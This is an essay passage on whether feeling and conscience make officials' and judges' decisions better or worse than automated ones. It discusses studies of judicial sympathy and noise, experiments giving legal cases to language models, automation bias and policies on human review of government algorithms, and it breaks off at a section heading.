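The philosopher Carissa Véliz would say that Arkin's variable isn't guilt. Her paper *Moral Zombies* (2021) adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind, in which a zombie is a creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. She argues that such a creature couldn't be a moral agent, meaning someone who can act for moral reasons and be responsible for the result, and she thinks the same is true of algorithms.

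She argues that only someone who has felt pain can understand what it means to inflict it. A system that feels nothing lacks that understanding, so its "values" can be at most items on a list, perhaps with numbers showing their weight. Because it can't feel, it can't value anything, and so it can't act for moral reasons. She concludes that an algorithm is neither autonomous nor accountable in the moral sense.

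If all of that is right, the responsibility for an automated decision has to lie with people, which matters a great deal for the law. But that doesn't show that the decision is worse. A smoke alarm can't feel pain, yet it protects a sleeping family better than a loving parent who is also asleep. Concluding that a system will wrong more people because it is not a moral agent requires the further premise that good decisions depend on something only a feeling being can supply.

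That something might be information. But much of what compassion leads people to notice can be described, and people can often build what they can describe into a system. A current language model would very probably flag the woman's remark about her insulin, because people have written so much about what happens when diabetics run short. It would also do so at the end of the week, when a tired official might miss the remark. That leaves the cases nobody foresaw, in which an official feels that something is wrong before anyone has a category for it. Those cases may be rare, but they may include some of the worst.

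Motivation is the other candidate, and evidence about people seems to favour Véliz, though it may apply less well to software. In *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) found that offenders with psychopathy judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. This suggests that they mainly lack the concern that would make them act on moral judgements, rather than the ability to tell right from wrong. But people without guilt are dangerous partly because guilt holds greed, spite and laziness in check, and ordinary decision software has no such urges of its own. Its owners set its aim, which may be a decent one.

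The argument from motivation is stronger where the owners' aim is the problem. Engineers can program a system to refuse, as Arkin's work shows. But the people who would have to program a welfare agency's software to refuse an order generally work for whoever gave it. Dart, by contrast, could refuse without the banks having planned for it.

An automated system's lack of feeling doesn't by itself mean that it makes worse decisions. It removes a protection that matters most in unforeseen cases and under bad policies, but it also removes some sources of harm.

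### The papal statements

The most prominent recent statement of this view is Pope Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching) dated 15 May, on protecting the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. In paragraph 99 he wrote that so-called artificial intelligences have no body, do not go through joy and pain, and do not know from the inside what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Danielsen and Roeser make a similar point about needs, as does Véliz about pain. In August he told a conference of public administration scholars that one of today's serious problems is that "decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines" (*Audience with members of the "Institut International des Sciences Administratives"*, 2026).

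He was more specific on 30 October, at a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life. In the Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he says that people must never delegate certain decisions. He warns that when an authority puts someone on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, that person risks being reduced to a mere piece of data. He therefore wants decisions about human life, liberty and the use of force always to remain under effective, informed and responsible human control. He also opposes giving AI systems rights or legal personality, because this could obscure human responsibility and leave the people they harm facing a faceless entity, a worry Weizenbaum also had in 1972.

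The three adjectives require much more than a person's presence. An official who signs off three hundred proposals a day formally controls them but is hardly informed about them. Leo XIV grounds his view in what machines cannot feel, but he doesn't appear to think that compassion is enough on its own. He said that perhaps the most urgent need was for institutions, especially international ones, with shared standards, independent supervision and clear lines of accountability, so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm.

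### What the view predicts

If compassion and conscience protect people, wrongful decisions should become more common or more severe when an agency removes officials from a process, and less common or less severe when it lets officials override the software. A rise in wrongful decisions after automation would be only weak evidence of this, because agencies often cut staff or tighten rules at the same time, and either change could cause the rise on its own. A better test would compare two offices, or two periods, with the same system and rules, where officials may override the software in only one.

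Even a clear improvement there might come from diligence, so the four mechanisms are useful mainly because each would produce different evidence. If feeling helps people notice what matters, reviewers who meet claimants or read their letters should catch more wrongful decisions than reviewers who see only a score. If the benefit comes from equity, overrides should cluster in unusual cases that the rule-writers didn't foresee, and should look reasonable to someone who examines them later. If it comes from forgiveness, there should be fewer penalties for small first mistakes, with little increase in fraud. If it comes from reluctance, more officials should refuse, complain or resign as the system does more harm.

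## The case that feeling makes decisions less fair

Arkin blamed anger and fear for much of the harm soldiers do to civilians. Other critics think that kind feelings can also make decisions worse, and some of their evidence is older than ELIZA.

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting what a person will do. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the file, often meets the person, and forms an opinion. In statistical prediction, someone puts a few facts into a formula derived from past cases. Meehl found about twenty studies that tried both on the same people, for instance to predict who would break parole or do badly at college. In nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the experts. At the University of Minnesota, counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing them and reading their test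 results and personal records. A formula that used only school rank and an aptitude score did about as well.

Later research mostly supports this. William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 comparisons of experts with formulas and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, which counts against the idea that officials decide better once they have met the claimant.

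Meehl allowed for exceptions. If a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight because he goes nearly every week, anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. The woman who was running out of insulin is a similar case. But people who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many, so they override correct outputs as well as wrong ones.

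These studies concern predictions that later events proved right or wrong. They didn't measure compassion or fairness, and no later event will show whether an official was right to give a grieving man a second chance. When a decision depends on a prediction, as a bail decision does, the studies are a good reason to doubt that a caring expert will do better than a formula.

### Who empathy leaves out

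Paul Bloom's *Against Empathy* (2016) has a narrower target, the sharing of other people's feelings. Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight, which lights up one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. People feel more for those who are nearby, attractive or similar to themselves, and more for one child with a name and a photograph than for thousands counted in a table.

One of Bloom's examples is an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues (1995). They told participants about Sheri Summers, an invented ten-year-old with a fatal illness who was waiting for a treatment that would ease her pain. Participants could move her up the list, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her up, compared with about three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt. A caseworker with one emergency grant left is in much the same position, and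 will probably give it to a claimant who is crying in the office rather than one who was too ill to come in.

Bloom argues for "rational compassion", which means caring about people's welfare without feeling their pain, and which leaves room for thinking about costs and numbers. He relies partly on work by the neuroscientist Tania Singer, who found that people became distressed when they practised empathy but felt warmer and readier to help when they practised compassion. So Bloom's argument counts against empathy much more than against compassion or conscience. A caseworker could phone the woman about her insulin out of concern, without feeling her fear.

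### Noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein make a different complaint in *Noise* (2021). They separate bias, which is error in a consistent direction, from noise, which is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same. If bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, then

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

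Suppose the right sentence for an offence is 24 months. The judges of one court give 24 months on average, with a standard deviation of 12 months, so their mean squared error is 144. A program that gives everybody 30 months has a bias of 6 months and no noise, so its mean squared error is 36. By this measure the program is much better, even though it is too harsh on every defendant and the judges are not too harsh on average. The judges do better only if the program's bias exceeds 12 months.

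Squaring is a debatable way to count errors, because it treats a month too many and a month too few as equally bad. But the judges' average does little to help the defendant who gets 40 months.

Judges can give very different sentences for the same crime. *Noise* describes a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by almost four years on average for the same offender. Kahneman and his co-authors divide such variation into three kinds, and compassion could contribute to each. A soft-hearted judge may be more lenient to everyone (level noise), a judge with a son in the army may be more lenient to veterans (pattern noise), and the same judge may feel generous one day and worn out another (occasion noise).

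However, the 1981 figures don't show that feeling caused the variation, since judges also disagree about what prison is for. To isolate the effect of feeling, researchers have to change how a judge feels while keeping the legal question the same.

### Sympathy in court

Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, tested this on more than 1,800 judges attending training programmes. Judges are a demanding test of the theory because their oath requires them to put aside their feelings about the parties, and most say they can. Elena Kagan, then a nominee to the US Supreme Court, answered "it's law all the way down" when senators asked her whether judges should ever rely on feelings.

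Each judge ruled anonymously on short hypothetical cases, without knowing that other judges had different versions. In one case, 508 judges had to decide whether a Peruvian man who had pasted a forged US visa into his own genuine passport had forged an identification document. The two versions gave him different motives, though motive had no bearing on the legal meaning of forgery. Half of the judges read that he was a father trying to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant, and the rest read that a drug cartel had hired him to track down someone who had stolen from it.

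A second case involved an imaginary law that let people use medical marijuana if a doctor "has stated" under oath that it would help them. The defendant got his doctor's statement only after his arrest, and the judges had to decide whether that was too late. In a third case, someone challenged a city's policy of strip-searching everyone who entered its jail. The table shows how many judges ruled for each party.

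| Case | Sympathetic party | Unsympathetic party |
|---|---|---|
| Forged visa | 56% (father) | 40% (man working for the cartel) |
| Medical marijuana | 84% (accountant dying of bone cancer) | 54% (19-year-old on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend) |
| Strip search, plaintiff suing alone | 84% (student arrested at a protest) | 50% (armed robber) |
| Strip search, plaintiff suing for a whole class | 65% (same student) | 51% (same robber) |

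In the visa case, some of the federal judges also had to sentence the father. A sentence may properly reflect an offender's motives, so these judges could lawfully be kind to him, and they were. But their feelings had already affected how they read the law.

The last two rows are the most useful for Bloom's argument. When the student sued on behalf of everyone the city had searched, her advantage over the robber shrank from 34 percentage points to 14, though the change fell slightly short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Wistrich and colleagues think the class action reminded judges of the other people in the jail, most of whom were more like the robber.

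The effect of sympathy is also limited. Even a contrast as stark as that between a hired criminal and a desperate father changed the outcome for only about one judge in six. Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials treated the two marijuana defendants almost identically, at 76% and 74%. In an earlier version of the strip-search case, 60 Ohio appeal judges read about either a robber or a nun arrested at an antiwar protest. The nun did slightly worse, though the gap could easily be chance.

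Short questionnaires may exaggerate the role of first impressions, because real judges have long files and time to read them. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, therefore gave 31 federal judges nearly an hour to read the papers from a real war crimes appeal. A tribunal had convicted a general of aiding war crimes by supplying the army that committed them. His lawyers argued that the prosecution had to prove he directed his help specifically at the crimes. Half the judges received an earlier decision that supported this argument, and the others received one that rejected it. Spamann and Klöhn also invented two versions of the general. Ante Horvat regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, while Borislav Vuković mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse.

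The earlier decision had no detectable effect, but the rates at which the judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the earlier decision would matter more than the general's character. None of the judges mentioned his character in their written reasons, which dealt with precedent and policy.

The sample was small, with 31 judges spread over four versions, and the judges oddly upheld more convictions when the precedent pointed towards acquittal than when it supported conviction. The precedent wasn't binding, so they were entitled to disagree with it, and a judge might have taken Horvat's remorse as a sign that he had never meant to help with the crimes. But these points don't explain why, unlike the judges, 91 students at elite US law schools followed the precedent and not the general's character in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in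 Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024).

### Football and lunch

Some feelings that affect decisions have nothing to do with the case. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, studied the sentences that Louisiana judges gave between 1996 and 2012 to first-time offenders aged 10 to 17. They matched these to the results of the Louisiana State University (LSU) football team, which has a huge following in the state, and used bookmakers' predictions to identify unexpected results. In the week after LSU lost a game it was expected to win, sentences were about 32 days longer, against an average of 514 days.

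Upset losses lengthened sentences but didn't affect whether judges chose custody or probation. Eren and Mocan found no statistically significant reduction in sentences after unexpected wins, so good moods didn't make up for bad ones. The effect of losses was larger for judges with a bachelor's degree from LSU. It also fell mostly on Black children, although sentence length did not differ by race in ordinary weeks. ThinkProgress reported that in a 2016 draft of the study, the increase was 46 days for Black juveniles and 8 for white ones.

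There were only 14 such losses, followed by 781 sentences, and the margin of error on the 32 days runs from about 6 to 58 days. The racial comparison divides this small group further. But Eren and Mocan found no effect from other college teams' upsets or from games LSU had not yet played, as one would expect if disappointment was the cause.

A more famous but less convincing study, by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011), examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on prisoners' requests, mostly for parole. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day. The rate fell gradually to almost zero just before a meal break, then returned to about 65% afterwards. Many people concluded that whether a prisoner is freed depends on when the judge last ate.

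Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of the cases wasn't random. The judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who seldom succeed, usually came last. Danziger and his co-authors answered that the pattern remained after they took lawyers into account. Andreas Glöckner (2016) pointed out that favourable rulings take longer to make. A judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will therefore produce a run of refusals at the end of the session without becoming less lenient, and Glöckner's simulations suggested that this could account for much of the drop. Daniël Lakens (2017) argued that the effect was too big to believe, because everyone would have noticed the disruption before lunch if hunger affected people's judgement that much.

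Hunger may still have some effect on judges, but this study is poor evidence of a large one. The football result doesn't have the same weakness, since the cases before a judge in a given week don't depend on Saturday's score. Eren and Mocan note that fatigue during the day can't explain the result, because the effect is present on Monday and lasts all week.

### The same cases given to language models

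If feelings distort judges' decisions, something without feelings might apply the law more faithfully to the same cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026; working paper January 2025) gave the war crimes appeal to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model received the agreed facts, both sides' briefs and the full statute. The precedent and the trial judgment were too long for it, so it worked from its own summaries of them. They instructed it to act as an appeal judge, uphold or reverse the conviction, and give a paragraph of reasons. They ran each of the four versions of the appeal 25 times.

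When the precedent supported conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs. The general's character made no significant difference to its decisions. GPT-4o differed most from the judges when the precedent was against Horvat, the remorseful general. It upheld his conviction every time, while the judges did so 40% of the time. Overall, the model behaved much more like the law students than like the judges.

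GPT-4o didn't follow precedent very strictly, though. When the precedent pointed towards acquittal, it upheld convictions only about 22 percentage points less often, and still upheld roughly three-quarters of them. Posner and Saran suspect that it leaned towards upholding whatever the lower court had done. Running one model a hundred times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than consulting a hundred judges.

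Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o more like a human judge by telling it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should do the same. The model then often mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation in its reasons, but dismissed it. They also asked it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges look past the rules to morality and consequences. It still upheld Horvat's conviction, and gave policy arguments for the existing rule.

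Some newer models did respond to sympathetic cues. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was more lenient to the likeable general, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher to him at one setting. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the cues because it worked from summaries, but by their own account the cues were in the facts and briefs, which it received in full. Models probably differ in how they respond, so a court that wanted one unaffected by such cues would have to test for this.

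Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, ran their second test on GPT-5 with a much duller case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had earlier given the same case to 61 federal judges. In it, a woman is badly hurt in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law has no cap, so her award differs by $500,000 depending on which state's law applies.

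Some of the judges imagined they were sitting in Wyoming, where the simple rule is to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The others imagined they were in South Dakota, which has a looser standard. A judge there has to work out which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, and then use that state's law. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both people lived. They set the accident in Kansas and the home in Nebraska, or the reverse, and made either the injured woman or the driver more likeable, for example with one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer. Together, these variations gave eight versions of the case. The judges had 50 minutes each, and Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 on each version 25 times.

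GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. This time sympathy had no detectable effect on the judges either, so it can't explain their errors.

The 52% combines two different results. In Wyoming, where the rule was clear, 10 of 13 judges got it right. In South Dakota 22 of 48 did, but Posner and Saran themselves doubt that the state's standard allows only one answer. A judge who gave more weight to the place of the accident and the hospital may have read the standard differently. But 14 of the 26 South Dakota judges who missed the expected answer made a real mistake, because they considered where the two people lived at the time of the trial instead of at the time of the accident.

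Some of the others may have been trying to be fair. The judges applied the Kansas cap in 31% of cases, when the law called for it in 46%. The two Wyoming judges who wrongly avoided the cap both invoked a public-policy exception. Posner and Saran suggest that judges who had read about the woman's injuries thought it unjust to cut her compensation by two-thirds. They distinguish this from sympathy, since a judge can believe that every victim, even an unpleasant one, deserves full compensation. The sample is too small to confirm this explanation.

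Gemini 3 Pro scored 100%, like GPT-5, but Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored only 50%. GPT-4.1 applied the law of the shared home state every time, so it was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming one. In the terms of *Noise*, it had a severe bias but no noise, so an agency that checked only whether its software treated like cases alike would have found nothing wrong.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) has the same problem. It compares the sentences that 123 retired judges and three families of language models (GPT, Gemini and Claude) gave in two fictional cases of rape and violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' sentences and were closer to the judges' average. The researchers treat that average as a cautious stand-in for the correct sentence, which nobody knows. But if the judges were all somewhat too harsh,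 a model that matched their average would be too harsh as well. The comparison therefore shows that the models had less noise, but provides little evidence about their bias.

A study of mock jurors suggests that removing emotion from a decision doesn't necessarily remove the unfairness that emotion has caused in the past. The psychologist Pekka Santtila and his colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet act as jurors in sexual assault cases. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models were more consistent than human jurors and had a higher threshold for convicting. But like the humans, they judged white defendants more harshly and were more inclined to consider a defendant guilty when the complainant had reported the assault sooner. Language models learn from what people have written, so they can acquire people's prejudices without the feelings behind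 them.

### Moods, mercy and harsh laws

A defender of compassion can fairly object that a judge who is upset about a football result isn't being compassionate. The judge's disappointment isn't about the child in court, and on Nussbaum's account it carries no information about him. So the football study doesn't show that concern for defendants makes sentences worse, and the parole study wouldn't show it even if its numbers were sound. Still, an agency that employs people for their compassion also gets their bad moods. An extra 32 days is a modest increase on an average sentence of 514, and the benefits of compassion could well outweigh it. The increase is much harder to accept if it really does fall mainly on Black children.

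Mercy is a better defence in the visa case, where many people would be glad that a judge found a way to spare the father and might say that this is what human judges are for. But Wistrich and colleagues had no neutral version of the defendant, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from kindness to the father and how much from hostility to the other man. Mercy can only reduce a penalty, whereas dislike may have led some judges to read the forgery law more broadly than they otherwise would have. In Ohio and New York, that meant a likely conviction for something that might not have been a crime.

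The judges in the war crimes appeal didn't give the general's character as a reason, which is a further difficulty for the argument from mercy. An official who bends a rule for the sake of equity can be asked to explain why. If the general's character did sway the judges, they either hid it or didn't know, and a higher court can't review a reason that nobody has written down. The argument from mercy therefore leaves the findings on sympathy largely intact. Those findings show that people read the same law differently depending on whom they like, at least in some kinds of case, though the accident case shows that this doesn't always happen.

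The results for GPT-5 are easier to challenge, because a legally correct decision can still be unjust. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house carried the death penalty, and juries often spared thieves by valuing the goods at 39 shillings, whatever they were really worth. A model with GPT-5's record of legally correct decisions would have condemned those thieves to death. The Kansas cap is a similar but less extreme case. The Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional in 2019, after the experiment with judges had taken place.

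Posner himself sides with the human judges. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that he asked in a lecture whether his audience would want law students as judges, since students apply the law as rigidly as the models do. *Judge AI* gives the longer argument that professionals are better judges than students and GPT-4o decided like the students, so GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals. This isn't quite convincing, because professionals may be better than students at running a trial or spotting a lying witness but worse at ignoring a defendant's charm.

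Pruss and Allen (2025) raise a deeper objection to hopes of a neutral machine judge. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, they argue that deciding what a legal term means and how it applies always involves a value judgement. If so, there may be no correct answer for a model to find. That is plausible for "most significant relationship" but much less so for Wyoming's rule, under which a judge only has to know where the car crashed. GPT-5's perfect score under Wyoming's rule shows that it can apply a clear rule reliably, which is very useful when the rule is fair. Experiments of this kind can't settle how often the rules are fair.

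The evidence counts most heavily against liking or pity for an individual, which helps only the people who inspire it. The 39-shilling verdicts had some of this weakness, since the young and the respectable benefited most. But when a judge objects to a damages cap because it leaves injured people with too little money, the objection covers the drug dealer as well as the paramedic. Justice William Brennan of the US Supreme Court credited empathy for his opinion in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which required officials to hold a hearing before they stopped a person's welfare payments. He felt for people who might lose their benefits by mistake, but the hearing was for all claimants, including those a judge might dislike.

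## The case that working conditions decide whether conscience has any effect

Justice Brennan was well placed to act on his concern for people on welfare. Nobody could dismiss him for a ruling, he had months to consider the case, and once enough colleagues agreed with him, every welfare office in the country had to comply. A benefits clerk may feel just as much concern but have ninety seconds, an incomplete file and software that offers no way to disagree. Some social scientists think this difference in working conditions matters far more than how compassionate either person is. In their view, most people have moral capacities, and the organisations they work for largely determine whether those capacities have any effect.

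### Ordinary people in organisations

This idea owes much to attempts to understand how so many ordinary officials took part in the Holocaust. Hannah Arendt, whom Weizenbaum quoted on policymakers who calculated instead of judging, reported on the 1961 trial of Adolf Eichmann. He had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), she portrayed him as more thoughtless than monstrous, a man who talked in stock phrases and seemed unable to see anything from another person's point of view. Arendt believed that his conscience worked as expected for about four weeks and then worked the opposite way, because the respectable officials around him all supported the killing.

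Eichmann was probably a bad example of Arendt's idea. Bettina Stangneth's *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011) draws on conversations he recorded in Argentina in the 1950s, in which he sounds like a committed Nazi who was proud of his work. He may have been acting the dull clerk for the court. The idea better fits the lower-ranking people who drew up the lists and the train timetables.

The psychologist Stanley Milgram began his experiments at Yale in the year of the trial. He told volunteers that they were helping with research on learning, and had them give another man an electric shock whenever he answered a question wrongly, adding 15 volts each time. The other man was an actor and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers went up to 450 volts. The results varied widely when Milgram changed the set-up.

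| Set-up | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The other man was in the next room | 65% |
| He was in the same room | 40% |
| The volunteer had to hold his hand on the shock plate | 30% |
| The experimenter gave his orders by telephone | about 20% |
| Two fellow volunteers (also actors) refused to go on | 10% |
| Someone else pressed the switch while the volunteer did another part of the task | 93% |

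The last version is the closest to office work.

Milgram argued that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. Later researchers have disputed both this explanation and his figures. The psychologist Gina Perry found in Milgram's archive that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people who wanted to stop, and that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real. Those who fully believed in the shocks were more likely to refuse, so the 65% figure probably overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger.

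The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think the volunteers carried on because they believed in the research. The experimenter had four set phrases for people who hesitated, and only the last, "You have no other choice, you must go on", was plainly an order. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2006, everyone who heard that phrase refused to continue.

If Milgram was right, a welfare official who is free of pressure from above should be able to follow their conscience. If Haslam and Reicher are right, the official may already be following their conscience by doing what the agency wants. Someone who believes that a fraud detection system protects honest taxpayers won't necessarily question its results just because a manager allows more time.

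The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman applied Milgram's findings to bureaucracy in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989). He argued that people feel responsible for those they meet face to face, and that large organisations weaken this feeling by dividing the work into steps. Each official is responsible only for doing one step correctly, so nobody is responsible for the result. In his account, ordinary office procedure creates moral distance even without hatred. Software can add further steps, and some of the people responsible for them may work for a contractor in another city.

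### From the front desk to the software

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky wrote about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion. He argued that their decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Many take the job because they want to help people, but there are always more cases than they have time for. They cope by making people wait, by concentrating on clients who are likely to succeed, and by expecting less of themselves. So a heavy caseload can keep officials from acting with compassion even where the law gives them plenty of freedom to do so.

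Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how computers reduced officials' discretion in Dutch agencies. Officials who awarded student grants used to decide for themselves whether an applicant was gifted and poor enough. They knew most of their students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. From the mid-1960s, computers increasingly took over the work, which forced the department to turn judgements into fixed criteria. Bovens and Zouridis call the next stage a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials still deal with citizens but fill in set templates and follow digital decision trees. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides nearly all cases, and the system analysts and software designers become the key people.

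When a student's parents could afford to contribute but refused, an official at the front desk had to judge whether they really were unwilling, which affected the size of the grant. In a system-level bureaucracy, a designer decides in advance what counts as unwillingness, and that choice applies to every student. A considerate designer could therefore protect far more people than any considerate clerk. But designers don't meet the students, and they may be working on something else by the time an unforeseen case arises. The staff who answer the telephone hear about the problem but can't fix it.

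Officials didn't always use their old discretion kindly, either. Bovens and Zouridis report that officials gave one girl less than a boy would have received, because she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Many agencies keep an official at the screen who is free to disagree with the computer, but automation bias makes this less effective than it sounds. People miss problems because the machine gave no alert (errors of omission), and they follow its wrong advice despite evidence against it (errors of commission). In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people doing a simulated flying task without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of certain events. People with a usually reliable aid responded correctly to only 59% of the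 same events when it failed to alert them.

Working conditions affect the size of this bias. According to research summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020), complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too much on a machine, while having to answer for their decisions makes them rely on it less. What they have to answer for also matters. In a follow-up experiment, Skitka's group found fewer errors among people who expected to account for their accuracy or overall performance.

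Automation bias isn't universal, however. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In all three experiments, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

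The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype "selective adherence". It is a serious problem for human review because a reviewer who has it would let through the errors that a prejudiced system is most likely to make.

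The 1,345 Dutch civil servants in the third experiment showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently been in the news, had made them more alert to discrimination. That would fit the view that circumstances affect whether people act on their conscience, but the experiment didn't test this explanation. The civil servants may also have differed from the public in other ways, or guessed what the researchers were looking for.

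### Laws that assume a capable reviewer

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green finds two flaws in these policies.

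People can't reliably do what human oversight policies ask of them. Adding a nominal reviewer is enough to avoid a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials with real discretion often follow bad advice from algorithms and reject good advice. Police in London, for instance, thought live facial recognition matches were correct three times as often as they were. Policies that demand meaningful input expect reviewers to understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information, but in several studies, explaining an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. Automation bias also persists after training and explicit instructions to check. Green points out that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

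The second flaw is that the promise of oversight makes people less critical of bad systems. Austria's public employment service defended an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise. When critics pointed to the algorithm's limitations, the service called it merely a second opinion that staff would review.

Green therefore proposes "institutional oversight". Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why the decision is suitable for an algorithm and show that the algorithm is trustworthy. The more a decision depends on individual circumstances, the smaller the algorithm's role should be. If the agency plans to rely on human reviewers, it would first have to test how people work with the algorithm, ideally with members of the public and then with its own staff, and keep monitoring the reviewers afterwards. The public or an elected body would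 then have to approve the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

This would have the elected bodies with power over the software make the moral judgement before it harms anyone. But elected bodies can also ignore their consciences, and a council whose voters resent benefit claimants might willingly approve a harsh system.

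Much of Green's evidence about accuracy comes from experiments, and people may behave differently in their own jobs. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this on 19,545 real applications to a selective American university. They built two models that were about equally accurate but gave more than 70% of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random for each application. A higher score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two models disagreed substantially.

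The officers didn't defer to the score even though a rise in applications kept them busy, so time pressure doesn't always lead to deference. Their conditions were otherwise good by most standards. They had essays and recommendation letters to read, they made the final decision, and the score didn't automatically advance or eliminate anyone. But the experiment doesn't show that the officers chose well, and a reviewer who barely looks at the score will be influenced as little by a correct score as by a wrong one.

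### Who gets the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, so the operators had to work it out from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the accident began, but had kept the reactor running.

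Green sees the same pattern in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The people nearest to an accident are sometimes at fault. Elish opens with the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and they criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine is driving. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors didn't charge the company. Elish's argument holds even if the driver was at fault, because it claims only that blaming the driver lets other people off too lightly.

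An agency can therefore benefit from a reviewer who protects nobody, because the reviewer's presence reassures the public and the reviewer takes the blame if something goes wrong. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) named their paper *Humanwashing* after the practice of using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safer than it is, much as greenwashing makes a product sound cleaner. They argue that the loop made sense for remotely operated machines because sensors sent information to the operator and the operator sent instructions back. Decision systems generally lack this feedback, so an official who refuses a family's claim may never learn what happened to them.

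*Humanwashing* is an argument about language and reports no new experiment, but it draws on a review of over a hundred studies of people working with AI. Working together improved the results when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This roughly matches the break-even calculation, and it means an agency can't tell whether its reviewer is a safeguard without measuring. Wilson and colleagues want anyone who claims to have a human in the loop to say who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether it makes any difference.

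### The Avola benefits tool

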